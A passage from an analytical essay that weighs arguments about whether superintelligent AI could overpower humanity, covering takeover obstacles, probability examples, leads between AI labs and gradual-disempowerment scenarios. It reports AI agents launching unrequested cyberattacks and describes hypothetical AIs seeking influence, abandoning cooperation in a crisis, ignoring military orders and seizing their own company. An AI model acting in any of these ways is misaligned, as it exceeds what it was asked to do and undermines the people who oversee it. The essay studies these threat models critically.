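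The researchers concluded that an AI would have to want extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it or failing to notice, and keep running without human maintenance. They also expected an attempt to take long enough for people to respond. One can object that they examined only means people already know about and that a superintelligence might find others, but nobody can test that objection, and a critic could raise it against any study, whatever its findings.

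The overpowering premise doesn't require extinction, so neither the RAND study nor Kaveh's essay, which is mainly about extinction, refutes it. But some of the obstacles to extinction are also obstacles to overpowering humanity. To rule without human consent, an AI would have to keep its power stations and chip factories running, and it would need people to do that work until robots could. It could force them to, but those workers could then sabotage it.

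### Control of the internet and control of territory

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) responded in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with equally bad goals could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that, and he called on AI companies to slow down.

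Security experts disagree about whether AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one who thinks that groups of agents could already do billions of dollars' worth of damage by breaking into only a few widely used software providers. Another considers it nearly impossible to take over the whole internet, because it has so many different networks and technologies, and asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, points out that criminals can keep the hijacked devices in an ordinary botnet for almost nothing, while an AI botnet needs a model and a great deal of computing power. The company that sells access to the model can cut the agents off, and anyone who runs an open model has to pay for the computers.

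The agents could loosen this "leash", as Lee calls it, by hijacking computers, but some devices, such as doorbell cameras, can't run a large language model. The agents would have to take over data centres, whose owners tend to notice unauthorised use of their most expensive machines.

Even if Amodei is right, he is describing an AI that does damage and controls computers, which is several steps short of controlling people. The damage he has in mind is smaller than that in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which itself falls well short of disempowering humanity. Steckler's helicopters would still fly, but the companies that supply their fuel and spare parts use the internet. An AI that held the network for a year could do far more harm to an army than one that held it for a day, but the army would spend that year trying to get it back.

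Amodei's warning does strengthen the hacking part of the case for the overpowering premise. Hacking is the route on which AI has advanced furthest, and Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. There is no comparable record of AI building factories or commanding troops.

### An illustration: five obstacles

Steckler's argument relies on the number of obstacles a superintelligence would face and the "compounding unlikelihood" of getting past all of them. He does not claim that any single obstacle would stop it.

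Suppose that a takeover by one route requires an AI to escape its developers' control, stay hidden, obtain enough computing power, gain control of factories or weapons, and defeat whoever still resists. It has an even chance of managing each. If the five are independent, the probability that it manages all of them is

(½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

If there are three such routes, also independent of one another, the probability that at least one succeeds is

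1 − (31/32)³, or about 9%

Suppose instead that a single factor determines whether all five obstacles fail, such as whether the AI is so far ahead of people that their precautions don't work. If there is a 50% chance that the AI is that far ahead, it gets past all five obstacles half the time and none the other half. Each obstacle taken alone still stops it half the time, but the probability of takeover is now 50%.

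A less extreme version lies between the two. Say there is an even chance that the AI is strong, in which case it has a 90% chance at each obstacle, and an even chance that it is weak, in which case it has 10%. One route then succeeds with a probability of

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵, or about 30%

| How the obstacles are related | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 9% |
| The AI's strength affects all of them | 30% | 47% |
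| One common cause decides all of them | 50% | 50% |

The difficulty of each obstacle is the same in every row. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on how difficult every obstacle is and still reach very different results, because they disagree about whether the obstacles are independent of one another.

The obstacles could also be related in a way that favours people. If every success alarmed them, so that the AI's chance at each later obstacle was only ¼, its chance of completing one route would be ½ × (¼)⁴, or about 0.2%. After a failed attempt, the AI may be able to try again, but people may also learn from the failure. Ten independent attempts at about 3% each would give the AI about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, but only if people learned nothing from the earlier failures.

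As in Carlsmith's table, each probability in the chain has to assume that the AI has got past the earlier steps. An AI that has escaped, stayed hidden and acquired a lot of computing power is probably very good at hacking and deception, so its chances at other tasks that depend on those skills are better than even. Its success so far is much weaker evidence of whether generals have put AI in charge of their weapons, or how quickly a factory can produce robots. Steckler's and Kaveh's obstacles are strong because they depend more on armies and materials than on the AI's intelligence. Cotra would reply that armies will want AI more as it gets better, so even these obstacles would depend partly on its abilities. The cavalry's horses and the floppy disks suggest that armies can go decades in peacetime without adopting better technology, but Ukraine's drones suggest that they adopt it quickly in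 a war.

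## Would one AI system get far enough ahead of all others?

People resisting a hostile AI would have other AI systems to help them. How much those systems helped would depend largely on how far behind the hostile AI they were. Bostrom thought that the first project to reach superintelligence might leave the rest too far behind to stop it, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far ahead the leading project is when the takeoff starts.

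### From a fast takeoff to a single leader

Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States did, but only about a month separated their first crewed space flights. The longest gap was five years. If a takeoff lasted days, the leading project would complete it before the runner-up's began, whereas many projects would advance side by side if it lasted decades. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

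A lead of a few months can leave one project far more capable than its rival. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

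The size of the gap depends on the pace of progress. If a rival is three months behind, the leader's advantage is whatever the leader has gained in the last three months. At METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

If progress were ten times as fast, time horizons would double every 0.36 months, and the same lead would be worth

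2^(3/0.36) ≈ 320

### Time horizons and power

An AI with 320 times its rival's time horizon would not necessarily have 320 times as much power. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, a factor of 1.8 puts its rival at 15 hours, and the rival can make up some of the difference by trying several times or splitting the work into smaller tasks. A factor of 320 would put the leader at about 8,700 hours, more than four years of full-time work. An AI like that could probably do research its rival couldn't do at all, but we can't infer from its horizon how many factories or soldiers it would have. A small lead could also matter more than we would expect from the ratio, for instance if it let one side find a flaw in the other's computers first.

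A team's initial size also matters. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. Another reader suggested that the team could steal what it needed, but Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a rich company's assets. He agreed that very fast, unexpected progress could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

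Even a much stronger power can fail to impose its will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. These cases show how hard it is to control people by morally acceptable means. They are weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't care whether its means are moral. Outsiders also have little to gain from controlling North Sentinel.

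### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo claimed that at any time since industrialisation began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

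The leading project could get far enough ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo estimated a more than 30% chance that one project would become able to take over, assuming Christiano was right about the takeoff.

He later found a mistake in this argument, described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. AI projects would behave like this if each relied on its own discoveries. But if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in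 time shrinks. Published research is like the wind because it helps every project.

The table compares two extremes. In the middle column each project relies entirely on its own work, so the lead stays at three months. In the right-hand column all progress comes from shared discoveries, so every project improves by the same factor and the leader's advantage stays at 1.8.

| Pace of progress | Advantage, if the lead stays at three months | Lead, if the advantage stays at 1.8 times |
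|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.8 times | 3 months |
| Twice today's | 3.2 times | 6 weeks |
| Five times today's | 18 times | 18 days |
| Ten times today's | 320 times | 9 days |

The argument that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner therefore also depends on the leader making much of its progress by itself. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A company whose own AI did most of its research might come closer to that share than any company has so far.

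### Leaks, trade and hardware

Rivals can steal ideas or rediscover them. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. But stolen ideas take time to use. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, since spies and companies would still work at roughly human speed. If he is right, a secret that takes six months to leak would help a rival far less in a fast takeoff than it does today.

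Christiano objected that a project that keeps its inventions secret will also grow more slowly than projects that trade, because it can't exchange them for the equipment and inventions it needs from others. A company can partly avoid this problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. But rivals can still train their own models on the answers the AI gives customers.

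Computer chips can either protect a lead or limit it. A rival that has copied all the leader's ideas but owns a tenth as many chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. But the leader can't expand faster than its suppliers can make chips and build power stations, which gives others time to respond.

### Sabotage by rivals

A country that can't catch up might attack the leader's project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The rivals have a reason to do this whether they expect the leader to keep control of its AI or to lose it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI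 powers are already in this position.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, because other countries could keep up or interfere if AI improved a country's forces gradually. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by finding an enemy's submarines or shooting down its missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

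Sabotage works only if rivals notice the danger in time and are willing to risk a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state that thinks it can still win the race also has less reason to attack, so a close contest could continue until it was too late for sabotage.

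### Winning by economic growth

A leader might also pull ahead by growing faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two competing blocs of countries. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that the other bloc can no longer catch up in time to matter. In the model, better AI spreads through the economy more quickly, experience with it leads to further improvements, and the profits pay for more hardware.

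A simplified version leaves out hardware and outside influences. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. The gaps also affect each other, with *β* measuring how strongly wider use improves the AI and *ρ* measuring how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The gaps grow if *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

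Suppose the two gaps start out equal and each would close at 20% a year by itself. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps shrink at 10% a year and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow at 10% a year. Because the gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale, a twofold advantage then becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen. In this invented example, the lead can grow even though copying would eventually erase either gap alone.

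Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some the blocs converged, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was sufficient but not necessary for that dominance. Acting early helped the follower much more than acting late, and an intelligence explosion was hard to counter once established.

The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and all versions assume that it reliably does what its owners want. Sytsma treats the results as a description of what could happen rather than a forecast, and uses a hundredfold income gap to mark the most extreme cases. Even a gap that large might not be enough for world domination, since a much poorer country can have nuclear weapons, as North Korea does.

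### How large are the gaps now?

The gaps between publicly available models are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, which Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind Anthropic. Any laboratory whose public model, open or closed, scores at least as well as Kimi is at most 93 days behind the leader on this measure.

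If these lags also apply to time horizons, the leading model's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long as the trailing model's for a lag of 93 days, and about 3 times as long for 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag directly from METR's data, at about 4.4 months. That lag gives a ratio of only 1.74 because the report used a slower doubling time for closed models, 5.5 months. It also estimated that the horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, so they were catching up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports a longer lag in hacking, which would be more useful in a conflict than most other skills.

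Raschka's figures also give a little evidence about whether leads shrink as progress speeds up. Five major open-weight models released since 2024 were 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days behind at release. These lags show no clear trend, and five models are too few to establish one. If the lag stayed steady while progress sped up, that would fit Bostrom's argument, because the same number of days would represent a larger gap in ability.

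At present, people defending themselves against the best public AI could run their own copies of a model about three months older. Private models may be further ahead, since Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A company can use such a model for its own research, so a takeoff could begin with a lead that outsiders cannot see.

### People with an advantage and AI with an advantage

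An advantage held by a country or company is different from one held by its AI. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Torges also puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

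Torges got the 23% by adding the midpoints of wide ranges based largely on gut estimates. He assumes that people have solved the problem of controlling AI, so the 23% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a state builds superintelligence to dominate other states but loses control of it, and the AI itself becomes the dominant power.

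Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to overwhelm the armies of superpowers should also expect it to threaten the state that built it. They are right if the AI could overwhelm those armies alone. But a country's advantage comes from its AI together with its soldiers, factories and power stations. An AI that turned against its owners would lose much of this support unless it already controlled these resources or could deceive the people who did.

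But an AI may need less of an advantage than a state does. Mateusz points out that an AI might be able to take over or greatly destabilise civilisation even if no country could use it to impose its own values on the world without unacceptable losses. It could also gain power through human institutions. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines AI taking over the company that built it, which then takes over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of war. By then he was less interested in whether one project could pull ahead of the rest, and found it more plausible that many powerful AI systems would jointly turn against people.

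## From a single dominant AI to many AIs and a gradual loss of control

Many AI systems could together end human control even if none pulled ahead of the rest. Since 2019, several writers have described how this could happen through ordinary business, with AI taking over a little more of the work each year until people can no longer take back control. A sceptic may suspect that defenders of the risk argument turned to these accounts because the one about a single AI had run into problems. The dates help to check that suspicion.

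### Many AIs before 2019

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that evolutionary development might slowly erode humanity's potential or its core values, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes. His 2014 book has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, which *Superintelligence 17*, from the book's reading group, defines as situations in which no single agent takes over the world. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) discusses one of them, in which billions or trillions of digital minds compete so fiercely that they have little to spare beyond what they need to survive. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "ascended economy", a network of companies that trade with one another and no longer need people.

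In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption of a single dominant AI for a different reason. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, developers build many systems that each do a particular job, such as translating or designing chips. Together these services could do anything a superintelligence could. One of the jobs is AI research, so the services could improve AI rapidly without any one system rewriting itself. Developers might also make an AI that pursues its own goals, but progress doesn't depend on it.

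Drexler lists "ample risks" in this scenario, including better tools for criminals and addictive applications, but he does not present it as a route to catastrophe. He thinks people could easily prevent the systems from colluding, and he argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Anyone who expects a gradual loss of control has to explain why people would hand over those decisions anyway.

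### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that an AI catastrophe would probably not involve a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other kinds of failure, which he expected to overlap.

In the "whimper", the trouble comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether he *should*. Machine learning widens this gap because it can test a huge number of strategies. If a police force uses AI to reduce complaints, the AI might learn to suppress them. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers only make them feel influential.

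At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world became more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and would judge that AI by measurable results as well. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

In the "bang" scenario, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training could produce them by accident, since an AI that wants influence has good reason to do well in training. These systems stay helpful as long as people could recover from losing them. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war or a cyberattack starts a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. They don't need a shared plan, because the change in circumstances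 gives each the same reason to stop. The failure could also be quieter, with an automated army one day ignoring an order from its generals.

The bang keeps more of the older argument than the whimper does, because it requires AI with goals of its own. Christiano also said he would expect something closer to the single-AI story if takeoff were fast enough. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the result to delegating all the world's work to 100 billion employees. People could not reverse that later, because the workforce could stop them and almost everyone doing any work would oppose the change.

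### Critch's production web

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) introduced the term "prepotence" for AI that transforms the world at least as much as humanity has and that people cannot stop. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described how competing companies could produce such a transformation without any AI seeking power.

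The story starts with software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another until they can operate without anyone else, and their last human workers leave with generous payments. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

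Critch tells the story twice more, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate themselves instead of being left behind, and the ending is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In his story, competition keeps companies moving in the same way. A country with strict rules loses business to one with lax rules, so correcting or closing a single company changes little.

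### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, a single abrupt event, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Its example of the accumulative type is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

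She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed and humanity recovered. She replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment in a single category, but they end very differently. In Kasirzadeh's example, nobody, including AI, ends up in control. Her account therefore doesn't need the overpowering premise and, like the case of AI-designed weapons, is better understood as a separate argument.

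### How economy, culture and state could stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of a gradual loss of control. Their account reached a mainstream audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). They start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think the larger part is that institutions need people to do the work. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what institutions do without it.

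**The economy.** Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work, a smaller share of income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make things for them. Employers also have reasons to switch early, because AI doesn't sleep, can be copied, and isn't subject to minimum wages or payroll taxes. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which speeds up the switch.

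Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. If AI writes, recommends and reads much of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it damages. A small early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's chatbot produced in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

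Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI ran the government offices and security forces, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often give their citizens less say. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

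Institutions may be unable to correct one another, because protecting one means relying more heavily on another that is weakening too. The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then still buy what they need, but they would rely for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The government could also restrict manipulative AI media, but that would give it more power over what citizens hear. More direct democracy would limit the government's power, but it would leave policy more exposed to any manipulation of public opinion. Meanwhile, companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

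Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In *relative* disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in where civilisation goes. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The five-step argument requires only relative disempowerment, provided it is permanent.

### Handing over control willingly

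MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, still assumes a superintelligence with dangerous goals, but not that it seizes power. It predicts that people will put AI in charge of important systems "willingly and enthusiastically", because AI makes those systems work better. The most capable AI will be the one people most want to use, so any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be running much of the economy already.

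The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AI. One has a team that tries to understand every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly, makes thousands more trades and earns far more. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic tasks limits how far this example generalizes. Speed matters a lot to a firm that trades all day, but a company that decides on a merger once in ten years can take a month to think about it with little harm. Competition therefore gives people a strong reason to hand over routine decisions and a weaker reason to hand over the most important ones. But enough routine decisions may settle the important ones in advance if the board sees only options that AI has prepared.

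The essay also argues that "we can just shut it down" is not a realistic plan. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour, but settled for a voluntary dimming of lights after objections to the cost and danger. A hospital that saved twice as many patients with AI would have to let some of them die if it stopped using it. These are good reasons to doubt that a sudden worldwide shutdown is realistic, but a society can also withdraw from a technology slowly. Germany took about two decades to close its nuclear power stations, replacing their output as it went. A slow withdrawal from AI would require substitutes for its work and an AI that did not act against people in the meantime.

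### What each version drops and keeps

| Version | What it drops | How people lose control | Why they can't take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's whimper | A single AI, a seizure, a plan | AI pursues measurable goals instead of what people really want | Correcting the goals also requires AI |
| Christiano's bang | A single AI, a shared plan | Influence-seeking AIs stop cooperating in a crisis | The AIs that remain are too capable to remove |
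| Critch | A single AI, a seizure, any AI that seeks power | Competition automates one role after another | People need the companies, which are well defended |
| Kasirzadeh | A single AI, a plan, AI in control at the end | Many harms weaken society until a shock breaks it | The collapse is too deep |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A single AI, a seizure, a plan | Institutions stop needing people | Strikes, taxes and protests no longer give people leverage |
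| MIRI | The seizure | People put the best AI in charge | A shutdown costs too much and needs wide agreement |

Every version still includes the claim that people can't recover. All except Kasirzadeh's also depend on AI becoming better than people at most of the work that matters.

### Owners, voters and protesters

The most obvious objection is that people will own the AI. If AI makes companies rich, the shareholders get the money and can tell the companies what to do. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, answers that owning capital didn't save England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost to other people who owned the new source of wealth, the factories, as shareholders would own the AI companies.

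Competition might still squeeze out owners who spend money on human purposes, and how quickly depends on what those purposes cost. Suppose two groups of companies each start with half of the world's capital. One reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year. The other pays its owners enough to reduce its growth to 28%. After fifty years, the second group still has about 32% of the capital, and its owners are immensely rich. Now suppose the second group grows by only 15% because people insist on approving every decision. Its share falls to about 8% after twenty years and 0.2% after fifty. In this invented example, supervising the AI reduces the group's share far more than paying the owners does, so owners are more likely to lose control by giving up supervision than by running out of money.

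Voters have a similar defence, since a government that answers to them can tax and regulate AI even if it doesn't need their labour. The comparison with oil states supports this more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them, although Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and workers.

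Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat people as onlookers and describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules for the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

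He is right that the accounts say little about resistance, but the machine-breakers are an awkward example, because they didn't stop the machines. Workers later won better conditions through unions and elections, partly because employers and governments needed them. Kulveit's group expects AI to remove this leverage. People still have it, so resistance has a better chance if it comes early. Different national policies would help only if cautious countries could keep up with the others, or at least defend themselves.

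### Would well-behaved AI warn us?

If each AI does what its owner wants, it should tell the owner that things are going wrong. Christiano made this point against Critch's stories. He asked why an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the board. He also doubted that loyal AIs would let people run out of food and oxygen while the AIs built more factories.

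Critch answered that the board might have told the AI to stop consulting it because meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that it would then serve the board less well, and the board might tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none could do so alone without falling behind. Critch sees this as a bargaining failure, which making each AI more loyal to its owner doesn't solve.

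This reply explains why a warning might not be enough, but it also makes the danger less mysterious. If millions of AIs gave people clear warnings, the problem would be like climate change, where everyone knows what is happening but it is hard to get countries to act together. People would also have AI to help draft treaties and check that others were keeping them. The gradual accounts are more convincing when they also assume that AI is somewhat unreliable, as Christiano's do, because then the warnings may not come.

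### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions, and how complex laws have become. None of these metrics directly measures human influence. For example, a company might let AI make nine-tenths of its decisions and still do exactly what its owners want.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and separates it from the probability that people will lose it permanently, because people could have little influence today but good prospects of regaining it. Using the scale requires deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that loss of influence still lacks a clear formal definition even for armed forces, where people might not detect it until they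 had already given up authority.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a precise measure for one person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = value the person could achieve alone − value they can expect with the AI

Both values are based on the goals the person had at the start. Someone who could have achieved 10 alone but achieves 7 with the AI scores 3, while good advice makes the score negative. The measure leaves out cases where the AI changes what the person wants, which is a large part of what Kulveit's group fears about culture. Nobody yet has a comparable measure for a whole society.

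### What has happened so far

In the gradual accounts, people give AI broad access long before it could take anything by force. This prediction has largely come true. According to MIRI's essay, early safety researchers argued about how strictly developers would isolate advanced AI, and few imagined that developers would simply connect it to the internet. Developers now routinely let models run code as well. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) notes that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents.

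Critch's version in which AI automates engineering before management also looks more plausible than it did in 2021, now that AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. But he also offered a version in which management comes first and said the order didn't matter, so he deserves little credit for the prediction. Those companies also still decide what the code is for.

The more distinctive predictions are that, after people hand over the work, wages should make up less of national income and governments should become less responsive as they rely less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite a workers' share of income that had been remarkably stable for over a century. In their simple model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Good wages today are therefore compatible with their account, which makes it hard to test early.

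*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while they still have jobs. The study distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from permanent, society-wide disempowerment, so evidence of the first doesn't establish the second. The boldest forecast comes from Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

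### A refinement or a rescue?

The move to many AIs doesn't look much like an ad hoc change in Lakatos's sense. Bostrom discussed multipolar futures in the same book as the single dominant AI, and Christiano and Critch wrote before anyone could see how closely matched today's leading models would be, so no failed prediction forced them to change their minds. They also added content, because their scenarios have implications for wages and taxes that a scenario of one AI plotting in secret lacks. The move is therefore a refinement, though so far a mostly theoretical one. Its main success is the prediction that people would hand over access voluntarily, but MIRI and Kulveit's group wrote after language models were in wide use, so they were accommodating that fact rather than predicting it.

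The suspicion that the argument is being rescued is more justified when someone uses all its versions at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers use "loss of control" in diverse and divided ways. If a sudden coup, a slow decline, a collapse and a prosperous world with powerless citizens all count, almost any future can seem to confirm the fear. But each version is more specific than the phrase. Kulveit's group would be wrong if institutions kept serving people well after they had stopped needing them, and Christiano's whimper would be wrong if people learned to train AI on goals that are hard to measure. The rescue is ad hoc when a defender answers evidence against one version by switching to another without lowering their overall confidence.

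The refinement also changes the overpowering premise. In Bostrom's story AI takes control from people who resist, whereas in most of the gradual accounts people give control away and AI only has to keep it when they try to get it back. This avoids many of the obstacles to an armed takeover, because people build the factories and connect the weapons themselves. But the argument then depends more on the claim that the loss is permanent, which has the least evidence because nobody has yet tried to take back control of an economy that runs on AI.

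## How proponents and critics protect or revise the claims

Someone who believes that superintelligence could overpower humanity might learn that most military equipment needs a human crew and has no internet connection. They could then become less confident, look for a way an AI could take power without that equipment, or reply that an AI which soldiers could stop would not be a superintelligence. Critics have similar options when AI does something they thought it couldn't do.

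### Four ways to hold a capability claim

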